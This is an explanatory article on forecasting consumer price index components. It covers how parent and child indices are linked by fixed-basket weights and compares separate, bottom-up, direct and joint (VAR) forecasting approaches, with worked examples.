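# Forecasting the Components of a Price Index: How Parent and Child Series Are Linked

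## How a price index is built from its components

A consumer price index (CPI) tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods and services that represents household spending. Its change over twelve months is the inflation rate that newspapers report and central banks try to hold near a target. The all-items index, called the headline, is built from several hundred narrower indices, or components, which range from broad groups such as housing to single items such as bread. Barkan, Benchimol and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting CPI Inflation Components with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks*, write that governments that adjust benefits, bond investors, and firms exposed to particular prices want forecasts of components, but that hardly any survey or market forecasts of them exist.

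Statisticians compute the headline index from its components by a published formula, so a forecast of one index carries information about the others. Some forecasters still model every series separately. Some use the series to help forecast one another, or link each narrow index's model to that of the broader index above it. Others forecast each series separately and then adjust the forecasts so that they add up. How much these approaches can improve forecasts depends on the rule for combining the indices and on how much noisier the small indices are than the large ones.

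### From all items to white bread

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the CPI and arranges it as a tree. The all-items index is at the top, and below it are eight major groups: food and beverages, housing, apparel, transportation, medical care, recreation, education and communication, and other goods and services. Each group splits into subgroups, and most of these split again. An index is the parent of the indices directly below it, and they are its children.

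White bread lies seven steps below the headline. In the item list that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes, the path runs from all items to food and beverages, food, food at home, cereals and bakery products, bakery products, bread and finally white bread. (Barkan and colleagues, describing the same path, put bakery products underneath "cereals and cereal products"; in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *revision 1998 item concordance* the two are siblings.)

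Components have much smaller weights at lower levels of the index. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 2. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), food made up 13.5% of the headline index in June 2026, food at home 8.2%, cereals and bakery products 1.0%, bakery products 0.7% and bread 0.17%. If bread prices rose 10% in a month, the headline index would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points.

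The BLS produces spending weights only down to a level of detail it calls the item stratum, such as bread. Below that level it publishes 82 more series, which are based on much smaller samples and have no weights. The published tree divides bread into white bread and other bread, for example, but neither has a weight, so an outsider cannot rebuild the bread index from them.

### The adding-up rule

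According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index*, a chapter of the agency's methods handbook, compilation runs in two stages. First, staff collect prices and compute a basic index for each of 243 items in each of 32 areas, 7,776 in all. For most items the formula at this stage is a geometric mean, which is not additive. The second stage is. Each basic index receives an aggregation weight, which represents the quantity that households bought in an earlier reference year, and the BLS holds that quantity fixed until the next update. The level of a parent index $P$ in month $t$ is then

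$$I_{P,t} = I_{P,v}\times\frac{\sum_i a_i I_{i,t}}{\sum_i a_i I_{i,v}}$$

where $I_{i,t}$ is the level of child $i$, $a_i$ is its aggregation weight, and $v$ is the pivot month, usually December, at which the current weights took over. The BLS calls the product $a_i I_{i,t}$ a cost weight. It estimates what the fixed quantity of item $i$ costs at the prices of month $t$. Cost weights add from the smallest cell up to the headline, so the same rule holds at every node for which weights exist. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* sets out a similar two-stage calculation, with a fixed-basket formula at the upper stage.

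A child's share is its cost weight divided by the sum of its parent's cost weights:

$$s_{i,t} = \frac{a_i I_{i,t}}{\sum_j a_j I_{j,t}}$$

To get the parent's percentage change, take the change in the summed cost weights, $\sum_i a_i(I_{i,t}-I_{i,t-1})$, and divide it by last month's sum. Multiplying and dividing each term by $I_{i,t-1}$ gives

$$100\left(\frac{I_{P,t}}{I_{P,t-1}}-1\right)=\sum_i s_{i,t-1}\times 100\left(\frac{I_{i,t}}{I_{i,t-1}}-1\right)$$

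Each term on the right is a contribution, which is the child's share at the start of the period times the child's percentage change. The contributions add up exactly to the parent's percentage change.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses different vocabulary. It publishes shares as "relative importance". In *What are contributions and effects?*, it calls the terms of the sum "effects" and uses "contribution" to mean the fraction of the parent's change that a component accounts for. Its example is rent between July and August 2024. Rent's cost weight was about 719 billion dollars out of 9,382 billion, a share of 7.66%, and the rent index rose 0.39%. Rent's contribution, in the sense of the formula above, was 0.030 percentage points of a headline rise of 0.081%, or a little over a third.

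### A worked example

Suppose energy has a weight of 0.10 and everything else 0.90, and both indices start at 100. Energy rises to 120 while the rest rises to 101. Energy then falls by 10% and the rest does not change.

| Month | Energy | Everything else | Headline | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100.0 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 120 | 101 | 102.9 | 0.1166 |
| 2 | 108 | 101 | 101.7 | 0.1062 |

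In the first month the headline index rises 2.9%, with energy contributing 2.0 percentage points and everything else 0.9. In the second month it falls 1.166%, from 102.9 to 101.7. Energy's share at the start of that month is 12/102.9, or 0.1166, and multiplying that share by energy's price change of −10% gives the fall exactly. A forecaster who still used the original weight of 0.10 would get −1.0%, understating the fall by about a seventh.

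When the quantities in a basket are fixed, a component whose price rises faster than the others takes up a larger share of the basket's cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Relative Importance and Weight Information for the Consumer Price Indexes* gives a real example. Between December 2016 and September 2017, energy prices rose 11.6% and prices for all items rose 2.2%, so energy's share rose from 7.039% to 7.683%.

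Contributions can also cancel. In July 2026 the unadjusted headline index did not change. Energy, with a share of 7.4%, fell 1.2% and contributed −0.09 points, while food and all other items each rose 0.1% and together contributed +0.09 points.

Many forecasting studies, including Barkan and colleagues', use log changes, $100\times\log(x_t/x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the index level. A series' twelve monthly log changes sum exactly to its yearly one, but the share-weighted log changes of components sum only approximately to the parent's. In the second month of the example, the headline's log change is −1.173%, while energy's log change of −10.536% multiplied by its share of 0.1166 gives −1.229%. The share-weighted sum never exceeds the parent's true log change, because the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. The gap is roughly half the share-weighted variance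 of the children's log changes. In a month when the children's changes spread by about one percent, the gap is about 0.005 points, which hardly matters. When energy moves by a tenth, it is 0.056 points, about the size of many monthly changes in the headline after rounding.

### New weights every January

The BLS replaced the basket's weights every 10 to 15 years for the CPI's first fifty years, every two years from 2002, and every January from 2023. Each update uses spending from two years earlier, so the 2023 weights came from 2021 purchases. The formula above anchors the new weights to the parent's level in the pivot month, so they affect only later changes in the index. Statisticians call this chain linking.

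Suppose the agency introduces new weights at month 2 of the example, and the newer survey puts energy's share at 0.08 instead of 0.1062. If energy then rises 5% and the rest does not change, the headline gains 0.4% and reaches 102.1. Under the old basket it would have gained 0.53% and reached 102.2. No single pair of weights reproduces the headline over all four months, so a regression of a long headline series on its components will not have constant coefficients. A twelve-month contribution that spans a January has to be computed in two parts, one for each set of weights.

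The weights can change substantially from year to year, so Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, let them vary over time in their formula for the aggregate. In the euro-area index they studied, energy's weight fell by 6.5% in 1999 and then rose by 3.4% and 5.6%, and the weight of unprocessed food fell by almost 9% in a single year. The formula that the forecasts have to satisfy therefore also changes from year to year, which complicates any method that adjusts forecasts until they add up.

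Government shutdowns can leave gaps in both prices and weights. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended most CPI operations, including price collection, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. The bureau's *2027 CPI Weight Information* reports that it also could not collect household spending data in October and November, which fall in the year of spending data used for the 2027 weights.

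### Published trees overlap

In a strict tree, every item belongs to exactly one branch at each level. The BLS publishes such a tree, but it also publishes aggregates that combine items from different branches, such as services, durables, "all items less food" and "all items less shelter". Energy, for example, includes gasoline, which belongs to transportation in the main tree, and electricity and heating fuel, which belong to housing. The monthly news release also divides the headline index into food (13.5%), energy (7.4%) and all items less food and energy (79.0%). This split separates items within several of the eight major groups.

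Researchers who download every index get the major groups mixed with aggregates that cut across them. Barkan and colleagues count 34 indices at level 1, directly below the headline, of which only eight are major groups and nine are "all items less" some category. Ten names, including "food", appear at both level 1 and level 2, and Barkan and colleagues note that levels and parents changed over the years. *BiHRNN* (Vilenko, 2024) lists the same cross-cutting aggregates for a later US data set of 350 indices.

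The 34 level-1 indices overlap, so adding them all up would count most spending several times. A forecaster who wants to build the headline index from its components must first choose a set that covers all spending exactly once. The overlap also affects any accuracy figure averaged over a level. "All items less food", for example, covers about 86% of the headline and largely moves with it, so an average over level 1 partly measures how accurately the headline itself is forecast.

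### Why lower levels are harder to forecast

Barkan and colleagues' data run from January 1994 to March 2019 and cover 424 US indices. The standard deviations below are for monthly log changes, in percent.

| Level | Indices | Standard deviation | Average months of data per index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (headline) | 1 | 0.33 | 303 |
| 1 | 34 | 0.96 | 198 |
| 2 | 46 | 1.10 | 150 |
| 3 | 51 | 1.31 | 121 |
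| 4 | 58 | 1.97 | 108 |
| 5 | 92 | 1.43 | 88 |
| 6 | 85 | 1.49 | 86 |
| 7 | 50 | 1.53 | 81 |
| 8 | 7 | 1.56 | 85 |

Components at the lowest level swing four to five times as much as the headline index, and they have less than a third as much history for a model to learn from. The table includes a monthly log change of 242.5 at level 5, which would mean an index rose elevenfold in a month and is almost certainly a data artefact. That reading alone, among level 5's 10,809, would push the standard deviation above 2.3, so the published 1.43 must exclude it. The average history lengths in the last column also look too low for levels 3 to 6. At level 5, for example, dividing the number of readings by the number of indices gives 117 months, not 88. Even after this correction, average history gets shorter at lower levels.

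Vilenko's Canadian data allow a cleaner comparison because every series covers the same 121 months. The standard deviation rises at each level, from 0.40 for the headline to 1.11, 1.56, 1.92, 2.29 and 2.93 at levels 1 to 5.

Much of this comes from averaging. If a parent has $n$ equally weighted children, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the parent's variance is $\sigma^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/n)$. As $n$ grows, shocks to a single child have less effect on the parent, but shocks common to all the children remain. With twenty children and a correlation of 0.1, the parent's standard deviation is 38% of a child's. For example, the seasonally adjusted price of lettuce rose 16.4% in May 2026 and 6.5% in June, then fell 16.4% in July, while the headline index moved by 0.5%, −0.4% and 0.1%.

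Sampling error adds to the noise, and no model can forecast it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) prices a sample of goods, and small components have small samples, so their errors tend to be larger. In the BLS's *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2012), the standard error of a twelve-month change was 0.07 points for all items, 0.14 for food, 0.20 for food at home and 0.43 for cereals and bakery products. In BLS figures released in late 2011, it was 0.50 for bakery products, 1.05 for bread and 1.51 for white bread. White bread had risen 4.8% over the year, and that estimate could easily have been off by a point or more in either direction.

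The components are less predictable than the headline index as well as more volatile. Volatility alone does not make a series unpredictable, since a regular seasonal swing is easy to forecast. When Barkan and colleagues used each series' latest change to forecast the next, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.29 for the headline and averaged 0.06 across the components.

### How forecasters measure accuracy

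A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. Barkan and colleagues call next month horizon 0 and go up to 8, while Hendry and Hubrich call it horizon 1 and go up to 12.

An out-of-sample test fits a model on earlier data and scores its forecasts on later months. Barkan and colleagues fit on the first 70% of each series and test on the rest. Hendry and Hubrich re-estimate their models as the sample grows, which is closer to what a working forecaster does.

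The usual benchmark is the AR(1), a first-order autoregression, which predicts next month's change from this month's alone: $x_{t+1} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, where $x_t$ now stands for the change and $\varepsilon$ for the error. For longer horizons, the forecaster uses each prediction as the input for the next. With $\alpha_1 = 0.3$, less than 3% of this month's deviation from the mean remains in the forecast three months ahead, so the forecast soon approaches the mean.

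The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared forecast error, so it gives large errors extra weight. Dividing a model's RMSE by the benchmark's gives the relative RMSE, which a researcher can average across stable series such as rents and volatile ones such as lettuce. A value of 0.80 means the model's RMSE is 20% lower than the benchmark's, but for lettuce that can still mean monthly errors of several percent.

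Researchers use the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether the average difference between two models' squared errors is larger than chance would produce. Barkan and colleagues report this test for their component results. Hendry and Hubrich chose not to use it because it performs poorly on samples as short as theirs.

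## The case for forecasting each series separately

The simplest way to forecast a tree of price indices is to fit one model per series, using only that series' own past. The forecaster can do this for every index in the tree, so that the headline, the groups and the items each get a direct forecast. Alternatively, the forecaster can model only the components at one level, then weight and add their forecasts to get a bottom-up forecast of every index above them.

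### Two procedures

Duarte and Rua (2005), in *Forecasting inflation through a bottom-up approach*, built 65 models for Portugal: 59 for items such as rice, footwear and hairdressing, five for broad groups, and one for the total. They modelled each index's monthly log change with a constant, its own past changes and past errors, and, where needed, dummy variables for the months of the year. They chose the lags for each series separately, using data from January 1988 to December 2000 and a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They used each model to forecast one month at a time, up to twelve months ahead.

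For the direct forecast, they converted the total's predicted changes into index levels and computed the twelve-month inflation rate. For the bottom-up forecast, they converted the predicted changes for each of the 59 items into levels, added up the levels using the items' weights, and computed the inflation rate from the sum. They repeated this, each time adding a month of data and re-estimating everything, which gave 37 forecasts at each horizon. In real time, a forecast that runs past January may need weights that the statistical agency has not yet published.

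Bottom-up forecasts are coherent by construction, but direct forecasts for every index generally are not, because each model responds to different features of the past. For example, Duarte and Rua's model for pork had only a constant and monthly dummies, while their model for the total had last month's change, seasonal terms and dummies.

An example shows why the children's forecasts may not add up to the parent's. Suppose a parent has two independent, equally volatile children, each with half the weight, and all changes are measured as deviations from their averages. 80% of child A's deviation persists into the next month, and none of child B's does. An AR(1) fitted to the parent alone will have a coefficient of 0.4, the average of the two. If A's deviation is 1 this month and B's is 0, the parent's is 0.5. The direct forecast for next month is then 0.2, while the children's weighted forecasts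 add up to 0.4. If B's deviation is 1 and A's is 0, the parent's deviation and direct forecast are the same as before, but the children's forecasts add up to 0. The two methods would always agree only if both children had the same coefficient.

How much it matters that separate forecasts don't add up depends on the user. A landlord who only wants a rent forecast doesn't need it to be consistent with forecasts for other components. A central bank that explains the headline by its components would have two headline forecasts, one made directly and one built up from the components. It may prefer the second simply because it agrees with the component forecasts.

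### Simple forecasts are hard to beat

Much of the support for separate models comes from a long series of studies comparing forecasts of headline inflation. Economists had traditionally forecast inflation with a Phillips curve, a regression in which low unemployment or some other sign of a busy economy predicts rising inflation. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) compared three sets of these forecasts over fifteen years with the naive forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. None was more accurate than the naive forecast, and they predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin flip.

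Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, looked at this over a longer period, using the price index for all US output. The figures below give each forecast's RMSE relative to that of their benchmark, an autoregression, for average inflation over the next four quarters.

| Forecast | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive (same as last year) | 1.03 | 0.94 |
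| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.94 | 1.22 |

The benchmark's RMSE fell from 1.89 to 0.62 percentage points, so inflation became easier to forecast in absolute terms, while it became harder to improve on a univariate model. The naive forecast's small lead after 1984 could be due to chance, given the sampling errors that Stock and Watson report. One quarter ahead, the naive forecast's RMSE was about 40% higher than the benchmark's in the first period and 10% higher in the second.

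Stock and Watson explain these results with a model that splits inflation $\pi_t$ into a slowly moving trend $\tau_t$ and temporary noise $\eta_t$:

$$\pi_t=\tau_t+\eta_t,\qquad \tau_t=\tau_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the change in the trend. Noise has no effect on the future and trend changes are unpredictable, so the forecast at every horizon is the current estimate of the trend. While the sizes of the two kinds of shock stay constant, that estimate settles into a weighted average:

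$$\hat\tau_t=(1-\theta)\,\pi_t+\theta\,\hat\tau_{t-1}$$

The weight $\theta$ is larger when inflation is mostly noise. Stock and Watson put it at about 0.25 in the 1970s, when the trend moved a lot, and about 0.65 for 1984–2004. At 0.25, the latest quarter gets 75% of the weight. At 0.65, it gets 35% and the last four quarters together get 82%, so the best forecast is close to the naive forecast, an average of the past year. Stock and Watson therefore warn against trusting any rule with fixed parameters. They recommend letting the sizes of the shocks vary over time or re-estimating $\theta$ on the latest ten years of data.

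Later work mostly supported the broad claim and qualified the details. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson ran 192 forecasting procedures on five US inflation measures. They concluded that Phillips curves beat univariate forecasts in some episodes, such as the late 1990s, but not on average since 1985. They also thought that, despite this evidence, a practical forecaster who was told that unemployment was about to jump by two points would still lower the inflation forecast. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, found that surveys of human forecasters beat models, often by a wide margin. A smooth path from the survey's forecast for the current quarter to its long-run forecast did about as well as the models or better. This supports using simple methods, but not relying on a series' own history alone, because both ends of the path come from forecasters who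 use much other information.

The surge in prices after 2020 was a harder test. Households, professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's policymakers all made large errors, according to the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025). In *Forecasting the Covid Surge in Inflation*, Watson (2026) found that, among models that use only past inflation, univariate models run on the data available at the time would not have done better, but models that included inflation in separate sectors would have. This is the most direct evidence against separate models so far, although it comes from one episode. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026) poses a more modest challenge. It found that, for US core inflation from 1983 to 2025, Phillips curves built on unobserved factors were more likely than traditional ones to beat a univariate benchmark.

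Nearly all these contests concern broad measures of inflation. As Barkan and colleagues observe, most forecasters assume that methods that work for headline inflation will also work for its components, but results for headline inflation cannot show that they do.

### Components have their own drivers

The argument for modelling components separately is that they behave differently. Energy prices follow commodity markets, food prices move with harvests, and rents change slowly as leases come up for renewal. Aron and Muellbauer, in *Does Aggregating Forecasts by CPI Component Improve Inflation Forecast Accuracy*, call inflation "far from homogeneous". They modelled ten components of South African prices, using information from each sector and allowing for structural breaks and institutional changes.

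The case for a separate model is clearest for energy. *Forecasting inflation amid high volatility* (Banbura, Bobeica and colleagues, 2025) presents a euro area model that forecast energy inflation better than various alternatives. In this model, when energy commodity prices are already high, consumer prices respond more strongly to them. This pattern would be hard to detect with an equation for headline inflation, because the index includes many other prices.

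Both studies use outside predictors such as commodity prices, so they are stronger evidence for tailoring a model to each component than for forecasting each component only from its own past. Some prices are hard to forecast with either kind of model. Duarte and Rua left out regulated prices because these change according to national rules, which an econometric model can hardly capture. They also left out housing because Portugal collected housing prices only once a year before 1997.

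Many item indices also do not change at all in some months, while the headline almost always moves. *Zero-inflated stochastic volatility model for disaggregated inflation data with exact zeros* (2024) points out that the trend-and-noise models economists designed for aggregate inflation largely ignore these zeros. Components also differ in how predictable they are. In the euro-area comparison *Enhancing Policy Insights*, health and education were among the easier components to forecast, and recreation and restaurants were among the hardest.

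### Fewer parameters, and mistakes that stay put

A model in which each of $N$ series can respond to last month's change in every series has $N(N+1)$ coefficients, including the constants. For Duarte and Rua's 59 items, that is 3,540 coefficients, compared with 118 for 59 separate AR(1) models. They judged the joint model unworkable.

Every estimated coefficient adds error to the forecast. For ordinary least squares with $k$ coefficients and $T$ observations, the variance of the forecast error rises by a fraction of roughly $k/(T-k)$. Duarte and Rua started with about 155 monthly changes. With that sample, the two coefficients of an AR(1) add 1.3% to the error variance. An equation with all 59 items has 60 coefficients, which add 63% to the variance and so raise the RMSE by about 28%. The information in the other 58 items would have to cut the RMSE by more than a fifth to offset this. Forecasters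 can reduce the added error by restraining the coefficients, and the rival approaches depend on doing so.

Separate models also limit the damage from bad data and sudden change. A reading like the 242.5 artefact in Barkan and colleagues' data would ruin the forecasts for only one index, whereas in an unrestricted joint model it would be a predictor in every equation and could distort them all. The same applies to a tax change or a new pricing rule in one market.

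This protection does not extend to a headline forecast built from the component forecasts. If the energy forecast misses by 10 points and energy has a share of 7.4%, that miss alone puts the headline forecast off by 0.74 points. A direct model of the headline does not use an energy forecast, though a surprise in energy prices will still affect its accuracy. When a break affects most prices at once, as in 2021, each separate model has to adjust to it using only the few readings from its own series.

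### When errors cancel and when they compound

An old argument for bottom-up forecasting holds that mistakes in the components partly cancel. Chalmovianský, Porqueddu and Sokol (2020), in *Weigh(t)ing the basket*, trace it to Theil in 1954. With two components, shares $s_1$ and $s_2$, and forecast errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ that have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the headline error is

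$$\mathrm{Var}(s_1e_1+s_2e_2)=s_1^2\sigma_1^2+s_2^2\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,s_1s_2\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

If energy has a share of 0.10 and a typical forecast error of 4%, and everything else has a share of 0.90 and a typical error of 0.3%, then energy contributes 0.40 percentage points of error and the rest contributes 0.27. A tenth of the basket therefore accounts for more than half of the error.

| Correlation between the errors | Typical headline error (points) |
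|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.67 |

If the errors in two components have a correlation of 1, their contributions to the headline error add in full, and at any lower correlation some of the error cancels. Errors in many components average out as their price shocks do. With 59 equally weighted items, each with a typical error of 1 point, the typical headline error is 0.13 points if the errors are independent and 0.34 points if every pair has a correlation of 0.1.

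Whether errors cancel depends on what caused them. A bad harvest and a delayed rent increase are largely unrelated, so the errors they cause partly cancel. An oil shock, however, raises fuel prices, air fares and eventually food prices, and separate models will underestimate all three. Errors from estimating 59 sets of coefficients tend to average out, but if every model shares an assumption, such as a constant average rate of inflation, the models will err in the same direction when it fails.

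Cancellation alone does not make a bottom-up forecast better than a direct one, because unrelated shocks to energy and rents also offset each other in the headline index. If every component followed an AR(1) with the same coefficient, and the forecaster knew that coefficient, the two methods would give the same forecast. The bottom-up forecast has an advantage only when the component models capture something that can't be seen in the headline's history, as with children A and B above. In theory, it should do better if the forecaster knows the true process for every component. With estimated models, as Chalmovianský and colleagues note, which method does better is an empirical question, and the results for inflation are mixed.

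They also found that forecasts were always worse when they gave each euro-area component its own model instead of modelling the components jointly, and they point to the co-movement between components that separate models leave out. Their separate models still shared a set of predictors, such as the oil price and the exchange rate, so the comparison is less informative about the small univariate models that most defenders of this approach have in mind.

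### Short, noisy items

Defenders of separate forecasting most readily concede that a single item may not have enough data for its own model. A monthly index has twelve readings a year, and Barkan and colleagues add that inflation's average and volatility shift over time, which makes older readings less useful. After they set aside the test months, their level 7 indices have about 57 months left on average.

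Defenders of separate forecasts respond by using a simpler model. Including last month's change in a forecast reduces the error variance by a fraction $\alpha_1^2$, where $\alpha_1$ is the AR(1) coefficient, but estimating that coefficient adds back roughly $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of months. With 57 months, the lag improves the forecast only if $\alpha_1$ is above about 0.13 in size. The average correlation between one month's change and the next among Barkan and colleagues' components was 0.06, so for a typical item a forecaster does better to drop the lag and predict the average change. Duarte and Rua's selection procedure left only the average change and seasonal dummies for pork and education. Stock and Watson's trend-and-noise model is nearly as simple. Its one parameter controls how quickly the sizes of the shocks can change, and they fix it in advance instead of estimating it.

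Duarte and Rua also cite Hendry's argument that simple models often forecast better than more elaborate ones because they are more robust to structural breaks.

Seasonal patterns are harder to leave out of a model. Duarte and Rua needed monthly dummies for 37 of their 59 items. With 57 months of data, the average for each calendar month rests on four or five observations, and estimating all twelve averages raises the RMSE by about 13%. That added error may be worth accepting for an item with large seasonal swings, such as lettuce. When the pattern is modest, the forecaster either estimates it badly or leaves it out. Other vegetables may have similar seasonal patterns, but a model fitted to one item's history cannot use their data.

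## The case for letting series inform one another

Forecasting each series with a separate model leaves out any information that one price's past contains about another's future. If an oil shock has just pushed up petrol prices, for example, a forecaster can use that to help predict next quarter's air fares before the shock shows up in the air fare data.

The standard tool for using such links is the vector autoregression (VAR). It has one equation per series, and each equation includes the past values of all the series. For $M$ series and $p$ months of history, it is

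$$\mathbf{y}_t=\boldsymbol\alpha_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\mathbf{A}_j\mathbf{y}_{t-j}+\boldsymbol\varepsilon_t$$

where $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists this month's change in every series and each $\mathbf{A}_j$ is an $M\times M$ table of coefficients. The diagonal entries link each series to its own past, and the others link it to the rest. Separate autoregressions are the special case in which all the off-diagonal entries are zero.

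### Why more information cannot hurt in theory

Suppose the forecaster knows the true process that generates the components. Let $f$ be the best forecast of the headline from the history of all the components, and $g$ the best forecast from the headline's own history alone. The outcome equals $f+\nu$, where nothing in the components' past can predict $\nu$. The error of the headline-only forecast is then $(f-g)+\nu$. Since $f-g$ depends only on past data, it is uncorrelated with $\nu$, and

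$$E[(f-g+\nu)^2]=E[\nu^2]+E[(f-g)^2]\ \ge\ E[\nu^2]$$

Both forecasts are right on average, but the headline-only forecast has a larger typical error whenever the two differ. Kohn (1982) and Lütkepohl (1984) derived versions of this result for aggregates, and Lütkepohl later wrote a book on it, *Forecasting Aggregated Vector ARMA Processes* (1987).

The two independent children described earlier, A (80% persistence) and B (none), show the size of the effect. If each child has a variance of 1, the parent has a variance of 0.5. The table compares the best possible forecast from the parent's own past with the best possible forecast from the children's past.

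| Months ahead | Error variance, parent's past | Error variance, children's past | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.340 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 0.436 | 0.398 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.459 | 0.434 | 2.7% |
| 6 | 0.489 | 0.483 | 0.7% |

The children differ about as much as they plausibly could, but the gain at one month is under 8%. It is almost gone at six months, because both forecasts return to the average. Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, points out that the two forecasts need not converge if the series' trend wanders permanently. Stock and Watson's trend-and-noise model gives inflation such a trend, so components could in principle help at long horizons too.

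### When the headline's own past is enough

Lütkepohl's 1987 book also gives the exact condition under which the components add nothing. In general form it is $\mathbf{w}'\Phi(L)=\psi(L)\mathbf{w}'$, where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights, $\Phi(L)$ describes how past shocks to each component affect all of them, and $\psi(L)$ describes how past shocks to the headline affect the headline. For a VAR with one lag and coefficient table $\Pi$, it reduces to

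$$\mathbf{w}'\Pi=\kappa\,\mathbf{w}'$$

for some number $\kappa$. In words, a tenth of a point added to the headline this month must have the same effect on next month's headline whichever component added it. If the components are independent of one another, they must all be equally persistent.

Components can satisfy the condition and still influence one another strongly. Suppose a parent has two equally weighted children, and each child's deviation next month is half of its sibling's deviation this month, plus a new shock of variance 1. Averaging the two equations shows that the parent's deviation is half of its own last value plus the average shock, so a direct forecast is the best possible, with an error variance of 0.5. Separate models of the two children do worse because each child's own history reflects its sibling only weakly and with a two-month lag. The bottom-up forecast has an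 error variance of 0.625, which makes its RMSE 12% larger.

In theory, therefore, the joint forecast ranks first, but either a bottom-up forecast from separate models or a direct forecast can come second. The bottom-up forecast is more accurate for children A and B, while the direct one is more accurate for the two siblings that respond to each other. The two methods can also be equally accurate without giving the same forecasts. Sbrana and Silvestrini argue in *What do we know about comparing aggregate and disaggregate forecasts?* that Lütkepohl's condition is sufficient but not necessary for the two methods to be equally accurate.

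### From component histories straight to the headline

A joint model of all the components seems to require forecasting every one of them. Hendry and Hubrich show that it does not if only the headline matters. Take two components that follow a VAR with one lag, measured as deviations from their averages:

$$y_{1,t}=\pi_{11}y_{1,t-1}+\pi_{12}y_{2,t-1}+v_{1,t}$$
$$y_{2,t}=\pi_{21}y_{1,t-1}+\pi_{22}y_{2,t-1}+v_{2,t}$$

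The headline is $y_t=w_1y_{1,t}+w_2y_{2,t}$. Substituting the two equations and collecting terms gives

$$y_t=(w_1\pi_{11}+w_2\pi_{21})\,y_{1,t-1}+(w_1\pi_{12}+w_2\pi_{22})\,y_{2,t-1}+w_1v_{1,t}+w_2v_{2,t}$$

A bottom-up forecaster weights the two component forecasts, which produces the first two terms. A direct forecaster can regress the headline on last month's components and estimate each bracket as a single number. Both methods give the same forecast and the same error, $w_1v_{1,t}+w_2v_{2,t}$. Hendry and Hubrich conclude that a forecaster should include the components' past values in the headline equation and need not model the components.

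For example, let energy have a weight of 0.10 and everything else 0.90. 40% of energy's deviation persists into the next month. The rest keeps half of its own deviation and also picks up 5% of energy's, as firms pass on fuel costs. The brackets are then $0.10\times0.4+0.90\times0.05=0.085$ for energy and $0.90\times0.5=0.45$ for the rest. Two different months can both leave the headline one point above its average:

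| | Energy jump | Broad rise |
|---|---|---|
| Energy this month | 10 | 1 |
| Everything else this month | 0 | 1 |
| Headline this month | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Forecast for energy | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Forecast for everything else | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Bottom-up forecast of the headline | 0.85 | 0.535 |
| 0.085 × energy + 0.45 × everything else | 0.85 | 0.535 |

An AR(1) on the headline would give the same forecast in both months. If the monthly shocks have standard deviations of 3 for energy and 0.2 for the rest, its coefficient is 0.69, so it forecasts 0.69.

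Because the headline is the weighted sum of its components, its last value can replace one of theirs in the equation, which becomes 0.5 × headline + 0.035 × energy. The 0.035 measures how much more a rise in energy adds to next month's forecast than energy's share of the headline implies. It would be zero under Lütkepohl's condition.

The equivalence also holds for estimated models. If the weights are fixed and the forecaster uses ordinary least squares with the same lags and the same months in every equation, the headline regression exactly reproduces the weighted sum of the component regressions. The shortcut therefore saves work but does not reduce estimation error. With Duarte and Rua's 59 items, the headline equation would have as much estimation error as the joint model they judged unworkable.

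Espasa and Mayo-Burgos, in *Forecasting aggregates and disaggregates with common features*, object that the headline equation gives no component forecasts, which policymakers want in their own right. Because next month's components are unknown, the equation also cannot forecast the second month from its own forecast of the first. The forecaster has to estimate a separate regression for each horizon or go back to modelling the components.

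### Why the ranking can reverse

In the energy example, when the forecaster knows every coefficient, the regression that includes energy has an RMSE of 0.350, less than 2% below the 0.356 of the AR(1) on the headline. With 155 months of data, each extra coefficient adds roughly 0.3% to the RMSE, so adding one for energy still improves the forecast, but adding six would cancel the gain.

Lütkepohl's 2010 paper tests the same trade-off by simulation. He generated five independent components with changing weights, fitted VARs to the aggregate and varying numbers of components, and repeated each design 5,000 times. When all five components had the same persistence, every added component and every added lag made the forecasts worse, though much less so with 250 observations than with 100. When persistence ranged from 0.3 to 0.95 and the models had one lag, including two components gave the best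 one-month forecast with 100 observations. With four lags, including more than one component was worse than including none. Including all five improved one-month forecasts even with four lags only when some components had negative persistence, meaning that a rise one month tended to reverse in the next, and including two was still best. The data came from a simple VAR without breaks, so real price indices are probably harder to forecast this way.

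The forecaster must also choose the lags and the variables, and a wrong choice reduces accuracy even when the data contain a real relationship. Hendry and Hubrich list four changes over time that can remove the gain from using components: changes in the weights, the correlations among the components, the effects of the components on the headline, and the headline's own persistence. They think the first three favour a model of the headline alone.

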